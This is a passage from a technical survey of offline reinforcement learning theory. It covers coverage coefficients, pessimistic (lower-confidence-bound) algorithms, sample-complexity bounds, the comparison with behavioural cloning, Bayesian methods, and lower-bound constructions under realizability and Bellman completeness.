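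The numerator averages the signed error, so errors can cancel. An example in Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, takes this to the extreme. An unknown line through the origin divides the plane, and points on one side of it earn a reward of 1. Each policy picks a point uniformly from a circle around the origin. Half of every circle lies on the rewarded side wherever the line is, so even a badly wrong estimate gives each policy its correct value of 1/2. Circles of different radii share no points, which makes the ordinary coefficient infinite. (There is also nothing to learn in this problem, since all the policies are equally good.)

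Nguyen-Tang and Arora's own measure, for problems with one decision per episode, adds an exponent. They call $(\rho, C)$ a policy transfer coefficient if every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[f^\star - f]\big)^{2\rho} \le C\,\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[(f^\star-f)^2\big],$$

where $f^\star$ is the true reward function. With $\rho=1$ this is the ratio above. A larger $\rho$ allows for data that thin out exactly where they matter. For example, suppose an action between −1 and 1 earns a reward only above some threshold, which is really at 0, and the density of the data just above 0 is proportional to $a^3$. An estimate that misplaces the threshold by a small distance $t$ is wrong on a share of the data proportional to $t^4$, but a policy that picks actions uniformly meets the error with probability $t/2$. No finite $C$ works with $\rho=1$, while $\rho=2$ does work. The price is a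 slower rate. If $C=1$, a mean square error of 0.0001 on the data guarantees that the policy's value is off by at most 0.01 when $\rho=1$, but only by at most 0.1 when $\rho=2$.

All of these refined coefficients depend on realizability. If the drug's effect peaks at a dose of 1.5, the true function is not in the class, and the coefficient of 4 does not bound the error at a dose of 2.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

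The slot machines mentioned earlier, known as a multi-armed bandit, are enough to show what goes wrong without all-policy coverage. An episode is a single pull, so there are no later states. Chen and colleagues give an example with two machines. Machine 1 pays 1 on average and machine 2 pays 0 on average, both with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset has $N-1$ pulls of machine 1 and one pull of machine 2.

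A learner that picks the machine with the highest average in the data will sometimes pick the wrong one. As $N$ grows, the average for machine 1 converges to 1, but the single recorded payout from machine 2 exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. The expected loss therefore stays near 0.16 however much data there is on machine 1. Chen and colleagues prove by a shorter argument that it is at least 0.075 for every $N$. Nearly all the data come from the best machine, and $C^\star$ is barely above 1.

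The problem gets worse with more machines, because each additional one might have a lucky record. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a bandit in which the best machine always pays 1/2 and the others pay 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. If the data contain one pull of each of twenty such inferior machines, the probability that at least one pays 1, and so appears better than the best machine, is 99.7%. They prove that, for any sample size of at least 500, there are bandits in which choosing the machine with the highest average payout in the data has an expected loss of almost 0.3, even though the best machine accounts for more than 90% of the data distribution.

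To see where the loss comes from, let $\bar r_a$ be the observed average for machine $a$ and $r_a$ the true one, and suppose that they differ by at most $b_a$ for every machine. If $\hat a$ has the highest observed average and $c$ is any comparator, then

$$r_c \le \bar r_c + b_c \le \bar r_{\hat a} + b_c \le r_{\hat a} + b_{\hat a} + b_c.$$

The loss can be as large as $b_c + b_{\hat a}$, where $b_{\hat a}$ is the uncertainty about the machine that looked best. Machines with few pulls are the most likely to look better than they are.

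### Subtracting the uncertainty first

The lower-confidence-bound algorithm, LCB for short, subtracts the uncertainty before it compares the machines. In Chen and colleagues' version it counts the pulls $N_a$ of each of the $A$ machines and computes the penalty

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}.$$

It then picks the machine with the highest $\bar r_a - b_a$. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the true average of every machine lies within $b_a$ of the observed one. In that case, for any comparator $c$,

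$$r_c \le \bar r_c + b_c = (\bar r_c - b_c) + 2b_c \le (\bar r_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a}) + 2b_c \le r_{\hat a} + 2b_c.$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised average, and the third because a penalised average never exceeds the true one. The loss against $c$ is at most $2b_c$, which no longer depends on the uncertainty of the chosen machine.

Coverage then determines how small $b_c$ is. A policy that always plays machine $c$ has $C^c = 1/\mu(c)$, so the data contain $N/C^c$ pulls of it on average. If $N \ge 8C^c\log(2/\delta)$, at least half that number turn up with probability $1-\delta/2$, and substituting this into the penalty gives

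$$r_c - r_{\hat a} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{C^c\log(4A/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty in the two-machine example is 0.10 for machine 1 and 3.19 for machine 2. The single payout from machine 2 now misleads the learner only if it exceeds about 4.1, which happens in roughly 0.002% of datasets, compared with 16% without the penalty.

But suppose the averages are reversed, so that machine 1 pays 0 and machine 2 pays 1. The data still contain 999 pulls of machine 1 and one of machine 2. LCB now picks the worse machine about 98% of the time, while the naive rule picks the better one 84% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound against machine 2 is $2\times3.19$, which is more than the difference between the machines. Pessimism protects the learner from an overrated alternative but can make it miss an underrated one, and the theorem's guarantee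 is weakened only against comparators with poor coverage.

### From one decision to many

With many decisions per episode, the uncertain quantity is the next state as well as the reward. The standard algorithm, value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB), estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state follows each state and action. Starting from $f=0$, it then repeats the update

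$$f(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\widehat{\mathbb E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\big] - b(s,a),\ 0\Big\},$$

where $\widehat{\mathbb E}$ is the average under the estimated probabilities. The penalty $b(s,a)$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records of that pair. If there are none, the penalty is as large as the largest possible return and the estimate is zero. Low values also spread backwards. If the data contain little about what follows a certain state, its value drops, and so does the value of any action that leads there.

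The proof reuses the comparison of two policies from the previous section. Suppose the estimated average over next states is off by at most $b(s,a)$ for every pair. Because the update subtracts $b$, the Bellman residual $e$ of the final estimate then lies between $-2b$ and 0 everywhere. For the greedy policy $\pi$ and any comparator $\pi'$, the earlier identity gives, in finite-horizon notation,

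$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) \le H\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}[e]-\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}}[e]\Big) \le 2H\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}}[b].$$

We can drop the greedy policy's term because it is never positive. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the discounted version of this inequality, also for an arbitrary comparator policy.

One step of the proof takes more care than in the bandit case, because the same records determine both the transition estimates and the values averaged over them. The usual inequalities for independent samples therefore don't apply directly. Rashidinejad and colleagues split the data into separate batches and use a fresh one for each round of updates, which makes the proof manageable but wastes data.

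If the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N\mu(s,a)}$, the remaining average depends on

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{\sqrt{\mu(s,a)}} = \sum_{s,a}\sqrt{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}\,\sqrt{\frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}} \le \sqrt{S\,C^{\pi'}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\pi'$ is deterministic. Only $S$ terms of the sum are nonzero, one for each state, which is why the number of actions does not enter the bound except through logarithms.

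### How many records are enough

"Tabular" results concern environments with finitely many states and a separate estimate for each state and action. Here the theory is nearly complete. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that VI-LCB finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return with high probability from

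$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

records, up to constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, which applies to any algorithm: with fewer records, it fails in some environment with some data distribution in the class.

With 1,000 states, $C^\star=2$, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the return is at most 100. Coming within 1 of the optimal return takes on the order of two billion records, and coming within 10 takes on the order of twenty million, regardless of the number of actions. For a learner that can query a simulator but has to cover every action, the sample count scales with $S$ times the number of actions instead of $S\,C^\star$, so with fifty actions it would need 25 times as many samples.

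Rashidinejad and colleagues' earlier bound has the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ where Li and colleagues' has the third. In the example, this raises the bound from two billion to twenty trillion. Li and colleagues remove the difference by reusing all the records in every round and making the penalty depend on how much the value of the next state varies. When this value varies little, few records are enough to estimate its average. Some algorithms from the intervening period also reach the third power, but only once the dataset passes a threshold, which Li and colleagues' result does not require. The threshold can be enormous. For one of these algorithms it is $S\,C^\star/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is again twenty trillion in the example.

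$C^\star$ can exaggerate the difficulty because it is the worst ratio over all state-action pairs. Suppose the data are uniform over 1,000 states and five actions, and the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state. Then $C^\star$ is close to 5,000. Li and colleagues replace $d^\star(s,a)$, the optimal policy's occupancy, with $\min\{d^\star(s,a), 1/S\}$ before dividing by $\mu$. This clipped coefficient is at most 5 in the example, and their upper and lower bounds both hold with it in place of $C^\star$.

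Yin and Wang avoid a single coefficient altogether. Their bound on the loss is, to leading order,

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\star}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_h(s,a)}{n\,\mu_h(s,a)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $d^\star_h$ and $\mu_h$ are the distributions at step $h$, and $\mathrm{Var}_h(s,a)$ is the variance of the reward plus the optimal value of the next state. Poor coverage at a state matters only in proportion to how often the optimal policy goes there. If that policy spends 1% of its time in a state with a ratio of 100 and the rest in one state with a ratio of about 1, the sum of $d^\star/\sqrt{\mu}$ is about 2, while $\sqrt{S\,C^\star}$ is about 14. That amounts to fifty times fewer records. In an environment where nothing is random the variances are zero, and the loss falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound for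 individual environments that nearly matches. They remark that offline learning in practice often does far better than the worst-case bounds suggest, and a bound that depends on the environment explains part of the difference.

### Data close to the expert's

If $C^\star=1$, the data come from the optimal policy itself, and copying them is enough. Rashidinejad and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could handle this case and poorer data too, without anyone telling it which it has. Their cleanest answer is for contextual bandits, where each episode consists of one randomly drawn state and one action. LCB then has an expected loss of at most about

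$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 states and a million records, the loss is about 0.0001 for $C^\star=1$, 0.001 for $C^\star=1.01$ and 0.01 for $C^\star=2$. Data exactly like the expert's give a rate of $1/N$, and even 1% of other behaviour can bring back $1/\sqrt N$.

The $S/N$ term comes from states that never occur with the optimal action in the data, where the learner can only guess. In other states, if the optimal action is much more common than the others, its penalty is much smaller, and LCB picks it almost regardless of the observed rewards. The $1/\sqrt N$ term comes from states where other actions are also common, because the learner has to compare noisy rewards there. Those states make up at most a share of about $C^\star-1$.

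For full decision processes, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the $1/N$ rate only when $C^\star$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/N$, and a rate of $\sqrt{S\,C^\star/N}$ otherwise. Their lower bound contains $C^\star-1$ instead of $C^\star$. They conjecture that VI-LCB achieves the lower bound for intermediate values of $C^\star$ as well, and they confirm this for one small three-step example.

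Making the penalty very large turns LCB into cloning, since it then picks the most common action. In a bandit with a single state, this can be the better choice. If the best action has more than half of the pulls, the loss from picking the most common one shrinks exponentially with $N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of the penalty makes LCB optimal both in this case and on poorer data. With several states, the wrong actions may be concentrated in a few states where they outnumber the right one. Picking the most common action then gives a loss of at least $C^\star-1$, however much data there is.

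Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, carried this comparison over to full decision processes. They assume that the total reward of an episode is at most 1, as in tasks where a robot either succeeds or fails. With $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ and logarithms omitted, they bound the loss of cloning by

$$\frac{(C^\star-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}$$

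and the loss of a pessimistic algorithm similar to VI-LCB by

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star SH}{N}} + \frac{C^\star SH}{N}.$$

For 100 states, an effective horizon of 100 and 100 million records, this works out as follows:

| $C^\star$ | Bound for cloning | Bound for the pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 1.1 | 5 (uninformative) | 0.011 |

More data would not improve the last two entries for cloning, because cloning also copies the mistakes in the data. Both columns are upper bounds, so the table doesn't show which method does better in a given environment. Kumar and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning can still outperform cloning on expert data if rewards are sparse or if only a few states require exactly the expert's action.

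Kumar and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, mazes, simulated robot arms and Atari games. They found that offline reinforcement learning could beat cloning by a wide margin when rewards were sparse or the data noisy, even when the clone was given an equal amount of expert data. The result depended on careful tuning, and they suspect that differences in tuning explain why earlier comparisons disagreed, in one case about the same group of tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the data contain little good behaviour and pessimism itself can hold a learner back.

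### What the learner is and is not promised

The inequality for VI-LCB holds for all comparators at once, so we can write it as

$$J(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'}\Big(J(\pi') - 2H\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}}[b]\Big).$$

The learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. A mediocre policy with excellent coverage may give a better lower bound on the learned policy's value than an excellent policy with poor coverage. The algorithm does not use $C^\star$ or need a comparator chosen in advance.

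With the notebook of the neighbour who never watered, the well-covered policy is "never water", which has a return of 1.75. The learner is guaranteed about that much, and a longer notebook can't raise the guarantee to the best policy's 2.25. On dry soil, the learner estimates zero for both actions, for watering because the notebook has no records of it and for leaving the soil alone because that earns nothing. Its choice between them is therefore a matter of chance. If the tie breaks in favour of watering, the policy is optimal, but the data gave no reason to expect that.

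The guarantee also doesn't specify what the policy does in states outside the data. The notebook has no data on waterlogged soil, so the learned action there is arbitrary. This does not affect the bound, because "never water" starts with moist soil and never produces waterlogged soil. If the next plant arrives waterlogged, the starting distribution changes, and so does every policy's occupancy distribution. Every policy then has an infinite concentrability coefficient, and the old bound does not apply.

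Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that an unbounded density ratio does little harm on states and actions that the comparator rarely visits. If the comparator spends a share $\xi$ of its time on them, the bound above grows by at most $\xi H^2$, because the value estimate for each such pair can be too low by at most $H$. With $H=20$ and $\xi=0.001$, this adds at most 0.4 to the bound on the loss, out of a return of at most 20. The bound allows that loss to fall entirely on a few episodes.

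### A coefficient nobody can look up

$C^\star$ depends on the unknown environment, so its value for the same notebook can vary widely. The first neighbour's notebook has $C^\star=1$ if watered dry soil stays dry, because "never water" is then an optimal policy, but $C^\star$ is infinite if watered dry soil recovers. The neighbour never watered dry soil, so both environments produce the same records with the same probability, and no calculation on the notebook can determine which one produced it.

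A user can run a pessimistic algorithm without knowing $C^\star$, but can't then use the theorem to find out how close the result is to optimal. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, under the theorem's assumptions about how the data arose, the pessimistic value estimate lies below the true value of the learned policy with high probability. The estimate therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's return that the user can compute from the data. In the two-machine example, this bound is about 0.9 for machine 1.

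To certify a small loss as well, we would need an upper bound on the value of every alternative. The same intervals give the upper bound $\bar r_a+b_a$ for each machine, but for machine 2 it is usually above 2. Ruling out a better policy requires good data on every policy that might be better, which is close to requiring all-policy coverage again.

### Averaging over environments

Pessimism evaluates a policy in the least favourable environment consistent with the data. The Bayesian approach keeps a posterior distribution over environments, which gives the plausibility of each in light of the data, and maximises the average return under it. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of environments that fit the data and $p$ is the posterior, the two objectives are

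$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M} J_M(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{M\sim p}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Ghosh and colleagues developed the Bayesian version for offline learning in 2022, and Ni and colleagues have turned it into an algorithm that doesn't penalize actions outside the data.

They motivate it with two slot machines. The data show that the first pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. After training, the learner gets 100 pulls. A learner with a large enough penalty plays the first machine every time and wins 50 on average. The Bayesian learner can use the results of its earlier pulls, so it can try the second machine before settling on one. If it tries the second machine ten times and returns to the first unless it sees at least six payouts, it wins about 90 on average when the second machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 when it pays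 out 10% of the time. Ni and colleagues' simulations show the same asymmetry, with a small loss when the unseen machine is worse and a large gain when it is better.

The advantage comes from being able to learn after training. With only one pull, experimenting would be pointless, and the Bayesian learner would be indifferent between the known machine and the unseen one if they had the same average reward under its posterior.

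Ni and colleagues also compare the pessimistic and Bayesian policies in the true environment, using a separate coverage ratio for each. The pessimistic ratio can grow without limit, while averaging over the posterior keeps the Bayesian ratio bounded. For skewed datasets like this one, they derive a definite margin in favour of the Bayesian policy. This is a different kind of guarantee, however, because it depends on a posterior that, for the unseen machine, contains no information from the data. In practice, a set of separately trained models stands in for the posterior, and where there are no records, the spread of their predictions depends on how they happen to extrapolate.

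Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains a policy inside such models. Without a penalty, the main danger is overestimated values, and Ni and colleagues found that long simulated episodes reduce it. The target for a value estimate adds the simulated rewards over some number of steps to the estimated value of the final state. With $\gamma=0.99$, that final estimate has a weight of 0.99 after one step and about 0.08 after 256 steps, so its errors matter much less. Model errors build up over longer episodes, however, so the algorithm stops an episode when the models' predictions differ too much. It therefore still uses uncertainty, but to end the simulation rather than to lower the reward.

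On 33 benchmark datasets, most of them for simulated robots, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new best results on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. This fits the slot-machine example, in which a pessimistic learner stays with the known machine and cannot discover that it is a poor choice.

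## When good coverage is not enough

The tabular guarantees require a number of records proportional to the number of states, which is infeasible when the states are camera images. Theorists therefore want bounds that depend instead on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. Realizability is enough for such bounds in supervised learning, but not in offline reinforcement learning, even when the data cover every policy well. A stronger assumption, Bellman completeness, makes learning possible with that coverage, but it is not enough for general function classes when the data cover only the optimal policy.

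### Bellman completeness

Fitted Q-iteration fits $f_h$ to targets that it computes from $f_{h+1}$. The average target for each state and action is

$$(\mathcal T f_{h+1})(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a')\big].$$

If $f_{h+1}$ were exactly the optimal action values, the regression's target function would be $Q^\star_h$, which is in the class by realizability. With limited data, $f_{h+1}$ is usually slightly off, so the target function may lie outside the class. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring $\mathcal T f$ to be in the class for every $f$ in the class.

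Adding functions to a class never breaks realizability, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a single added function can break completeness. For example, a class that contains only $Q^\star$ is complete, because $\mathcal T Q^\star = Q^\star$. Suppose we add one alternative estimate for the last morning in the plant example, in which dry soil is worth 0.2 instead of 0. If we work backwards from this estimate, leaving moist soil alone is worth 1.6 instead of 1.5 on the second morning and 2.3 instead of 2.25 on the first. The class still contains $Q^\star$, but it has no functions with these new values, so it is no longer complete. Switching to a larger neural network therefore doesn't necessarily make completeness more likely to hold.

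Skipping the backward regression and picking the $f$ with the smallest squared Bellman error on the data can select a wrong function. This error includes the variance of the targets, which differs between candidates, unlike in fitted Q-iteration. For example, a correct estimate whose targets have a variance of 0.25 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a wrong one with noiseless targets and a residual of 0.3 everywhere has an error of only $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The standard remedy is to fit a second function to the same targets and subtract its squared error. This removes the variance only if the second function's class contains $\mathcal T f$, which is the completeness condition again.

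When completeness holds and the data cover all policies, fitted Q-iteration needs a number of records polynomial in the horizon, the coverage coefficient and $\log|\mathcal F|$. In 2019, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* conjectured that realizability and coverage are not enough without completeness, and a proof followed a few years later.

### Linear values with a hidden direction

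Zanette (2021) gave an early separation between offline and online learning in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. The optimal action values are linear, $Q^\star(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown coefficients $\theta$. Someone who knows the family of possible environments, but not which one the learner faces, picks the state–action pairs for the dataset. For each pair, the learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had unlimited samples.

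Even an exact record of rewards and transitions can be uninformative. Suppose the value of a state-action pair is its single feature times an unknown parameter $\theta$, and the discount factor is $\gamma$. If a pair with feature $\gamma$ and reward 0 leads to a state whose best action has feature 1, its Bellman equation is $\gamma\theta = 0 + \gamma\cdot\theta$, which holds for every $\theta$. Only a pair with a feature larger than $\gamma$ would provide any information about $\theta$.

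Zanette's construction hides this informative region in $d$ dimensions. At the start, the learner can take a safe action that gives reward 1/2 and ends the episode, or it can choose any vector $a$ of length at most 1 with no negative entries. A hidden unit vector $w$ determines what happens next. With probability $a^\top w/\gamma$, capped at 1, the learner gets to choose another vector, and otherwise the episode ends. In one version of the environment, choosing a vector never gives a reward. In the other, choosing $a$ gives reward $a^\top w-\gamma$ whenever that is positive, and the optimal value of choosing $a$ is $a^\top w$. The best return from choosing vectors is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second, so the learner must know which version it is in to decide whether to take the safe action.

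The two versions differ only for vectors that point nearly along $w$, within about 8 degrees if $\gamma=0.99$. In 21 dimensions, any dataset with fewer than 200 billion vectors misses this region for some $w$. An online learner needs only 22 policies, because it can work out $w$ from the transition probabilities of 21 ordinary vectors and then try $w$ itself. The offline learner can work out $w$ in the same way, but it cannot then try $w$ to collect the one record it needs.

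The result depends on the infinite horizon, since $dH$ well-chosen pairs would be enough with a fixed horizon $H$ and exact records. The result also left the 2019 conjecture open. As Foster and colleagues note, no data distribution has a finite concentrability coefficient in Zanette's family, so poor coverage could still explain the failure.

### Covered states that no policy can reach

Foster and colleagues settled the conjecture with a family of environments that have good coverage, with a concentrability coefficient of at most 16 across all policies. Each environment has two actions, and the function class has two candidates, which include the action values of every policy. Any algorithm still needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records to avoid losing a constant fraction of the largest possible return. A version of the construction works with a horizon of three.

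The data in this family of environments include states that no policy can reach. A concentrability coefficient becomes large when something is missing from the data, so these extra states don't increase it. They do harm here because the set of reachable states differs between environments in the family. With many states and few records, the learner rarely sees the same state twice and cannot separate what happens in reachable states from what happens in unreachable ones. The same assumptions would be sufficient if the learner could restart a simulator from the states in the data.

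Real logs contain only states that someone reached, so Foster and colleagues also prove a bound for data from a mixture of policies. Apart from constants, it requires at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}$$

records, where $C\ge 64$ bounds the coverage coefficient. This rules out any guarantee that is polynomial in $C$ and the effective horizon and independent of $S$. For $C=64$, however, the middle term is only 4, so the bound has little force when coverage is that good.

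The mixture is also unnatural in that it contains records from only the first two steps of an episode. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether complete episodes recorded under one policy would help. They study policy evaluation, in which the learner estimates the return of a given policy, and assume that the class contains this policy's action values but not necessarily those of other policies.

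Jia and colleagues' analysis merges states to which every function in the class gives the same values, since these functions cannot be used to tell the states apart. Suppose one such state leads to A and another to B, and their immediate rewards offset the difference in later rewards. The policy visits only the state that leads to A. If 10% of the two states' combined records come from that state, the merged model predicts that the policy reaches A 10% of the time, when it always does. Jia and colleagues show that coverage in the merged model, not in the real environment, determines how much data policy evaluation needs in the worst case. In one of their examples, the coverage coefficient grows no faster than $H^3$ in the real environment but exponentially in $H$ in the merged model. They then convert this example into an equally hard one in which the data consist of complete episodes.

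### Four functions and a safe choice

None of these hard examples satisfies Bellman completeness. Meanwhile, pessimism had made it sufficient for the data to cover a single policy in the tabular case, which raised the question of whether completeness would allow the same for large state spaces. The known results that assume completeness are as follows.

| Action values in the class | Policies the data cover | Function class | Is this enough? |
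|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy's | All | General | Yes |
| Every policy's | Comparator only | General | Yes |
| Optimal policy's | Optimal only | Linear | Yes |
| Optimal policy's | Optimal only | General | No |

For the linear case, *A Tutorial* describes a polynomial-time algorithm that Golowich and Moitra published in 2024. The negative answer in the last row comes from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026), which uses an example with three decisions.

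| State | Actions | Outcome | Actions in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $u$, $v$ | One pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and leads to a random state in group B. | Both, equally often |
| $m$ states in group A, $m$ in group B | One | Pays 0. Group A leads to $s_A$ and group B to $s_B$. | The only one |
| $s_A$ | $x$, $y$, $z$ | $z$ pays 0. One of $x$ and $y$ pays 1 and the other $-2$. | $z$ |
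| $s_B$ | $x$, $y$, $z$ | $z$ pays 1. One of $x$ and $y$ pays 0 and the other $-2$. | $z$ |

The learner doesn't know whether $u$ or $v$ leads to group B, which middle states are in which group, or which of $x$ and $y$ gives reward $-2$. The optimal policy takes the higher-reward action at $s_1$ and then $z$ at $s_B$, for a return of $3/2+\Delta$. Every step of this path is at least half as frequent in the data as under the optimal policy, so $C^\star=2$.

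Four candidate functions are enough for realizability and completeness. The best actions at $s_A$ and $s_B$ both give reward 1, so the optimal value of every middle state is 1. At $s_1$, the optimal action values are $3/2$ and $3/2+\Delta$. There are two ways to assign these values to $u$ and $v$, and two possibilities for $x$ and $y$, which gives four functions. Working backwards from either version of the last step gives 1 for every middle state and then the correct values at $s_1$, so the class is complete.

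Under these functions, confusing $u$ with $v$ lowers the return by only $\Delta$, but this assumes the learner knows what to do at $s_A$. The data contain no records of $x$ or $y$, and guessing between them earns $-1/2$ on average, so the learner should take $z$. Its return is then $3/2+\Delta$ if it goes through group B but only $1/2$ if it goes through group A, so the wrong first action lowers the return by $1+\Delta$.

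To find the right one, the learner could compare the average rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records. Alternatively, it could look for a middle state that appears in two records, once as the result of $u$ or $v$ and once as the starting point of the move to $s_A$ or $s_B$. One such match settles the question. The records are separate transitions, though, so matches occur only by chance and take on the order of $\sqrt S$ records. The function class doesn't help, because it gives all middle states the same value. Liu and colleagues prove that a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least on the order of

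$$\frac1\varepsilon\,\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records. Suppose each group has a million states, $\Delta$ is 0.001, and the data contain 100 records from each of the three steps. The chance of a match is about 0.5%. By the inequalities in their proof, any algorithm loses at least 0.45 on average over the family, and tossing a coin between $u$ and $v$ loses about 0.5.

In the short example, one complete episode would show where its first action leads. Liu and colleagues therefore add more layers of middle states for trajectory data. In each layer, the policy that records the data chooses with equal probability between an action that stays within the group and one that has a penalty of 2 and jumps to a random state in either group. After one jump, the end of the episode contains no information about its first action. With 20 such layers, only about one episode in a million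 has no jump, yet the coverage coefficient is still at most 4.

A large action gap makes the optimal policy learnable here, but not every comparator policy. Suppose $u$ gives reward 1 with probability 0.6 and $v$ gives reward 1 with probability 0.5, whichever group they lead to. The learner can quickly tell which action has the higher expected reward, but it still can't match the well-covered policy that goes to $s_B$ and takes $z$, because it doesn't know which action leads to $s_B$. By contrast, the tabular guarantee for pessimistic value iteration holds for all comparators at once.

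### Estimating values and choosing a policy

In this example, the data limit the possible value functions to four that nearly agree along the optimal path. The learner must then choose a policy that is safe under all four. Liu and colleagues separate these two tasks, narrowing the value functions and choosing a policy, in the general case.

Pessimism, as defined earlier, evaluates each policy in its least favourable environment. A class of optimal value functions doesn't allow this directly, because it gives only the optimal policy's return in each candidate environment. Some algorithms instead pick the candidate function with the lowest optimal value and act greedily on it, which can perform badly. Suppose one candidate gives action $x$ a reward of 1 and $y$ a reward of 0, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The second has the lower optimal value, so the algorithm takes $y$ and loses 1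 if the first is true. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case reward gives $x$, which loses at most 0.02.

The framework starts from a set $\mathcal F_{\text{conf}}$ of functions that fit the data and the set $\mathcal M_{\text{conf}}$ of environments whose optimal action values are in it. The learner picks a distribution $\rho$ over policies, and an adversary picks an environment $M$, with optimal policy $\pi_M$. The offline decision-estimation coefficient is

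$$\mathrm{Dec}_\eta = \min_{\rho}\max_{M\in\mathcal M_{\text{conf}}}\Big\{J_M(\pi_M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)]-\eta\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\text{conf}}}D^{\pi_M}(f\,\|\,M)\Big\}.$$

The discrepancy $D^{\pi}(f\,\|\,M)$ is the square of the total expected Bellman residual of $f$ along the path of $\pi$ in $M$, and $\eta>0$ sets its weight. The true environment $M^\star$ is one of the adversary's options, so adding its discrepancy back gives

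$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \mathrm{Dec}_\eta+\eta\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\text{conf}}}D^{\pi^\star}(f\,\|\,M^\star).$$

The second term is the estimation error. With completeness, it is at most on the order of $C^\star/n$, up to horizon and logarithmic factors. In the example above, it is only $\Delta^2$ even if the data exclude none of the four functions, because the candidates differ by at most $\Delta$ along the optimal path. The first term is at least $(1+\Delta)/2-\eta\Delta^2$. The sum is therefore at least 1/2 for every $\eta$, and nearly all of it comes from the difficulty of choosing.

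Online theory has a similar coefficient, but it measures the discrepancy under the learner's own policy. This makes sense online because running the policy produces data that can refute a wrong model. For example, the learner could play $u$ once and see whether it ends up in $s_A$ or $s_B$. An offline learner has to commit to a policy without seeing any data from it. The offline coefficient therefore uses each candidate environment's optimal policy, so that the bound depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

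Extra assumptions can make the choice easier. If the best action in every state beats the next best by at least $\Delta$, Liu and colleagues bound the coefficient by $H^2/(2\eta\Delta^2)$ plus $\eta$ times the estimation error. With the best $\eta$, the loss is at most $2H/\Delta$ times the square root of the estimation error, so the required data grow with $1/\Delta^2$, as in the lower bound. Penalizing the policy for departing from a reference policy reduces the number of records needed from the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the guarantee then applies to the return minus the penalty.

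### What whole trajectories can add

In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025, revised 2026) prove a positive result under different assumptions. They assume that the data are complete episodes from one policy, that the data cover all policies with coefficient $C_0$, and that every policy's action values are linear in $d$ known features. Under these assumptions, about $C_0^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, regardless of the number of states. Estimating the return of a given policy takes about $C_0^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and requires knowing the policy that recorded the data.

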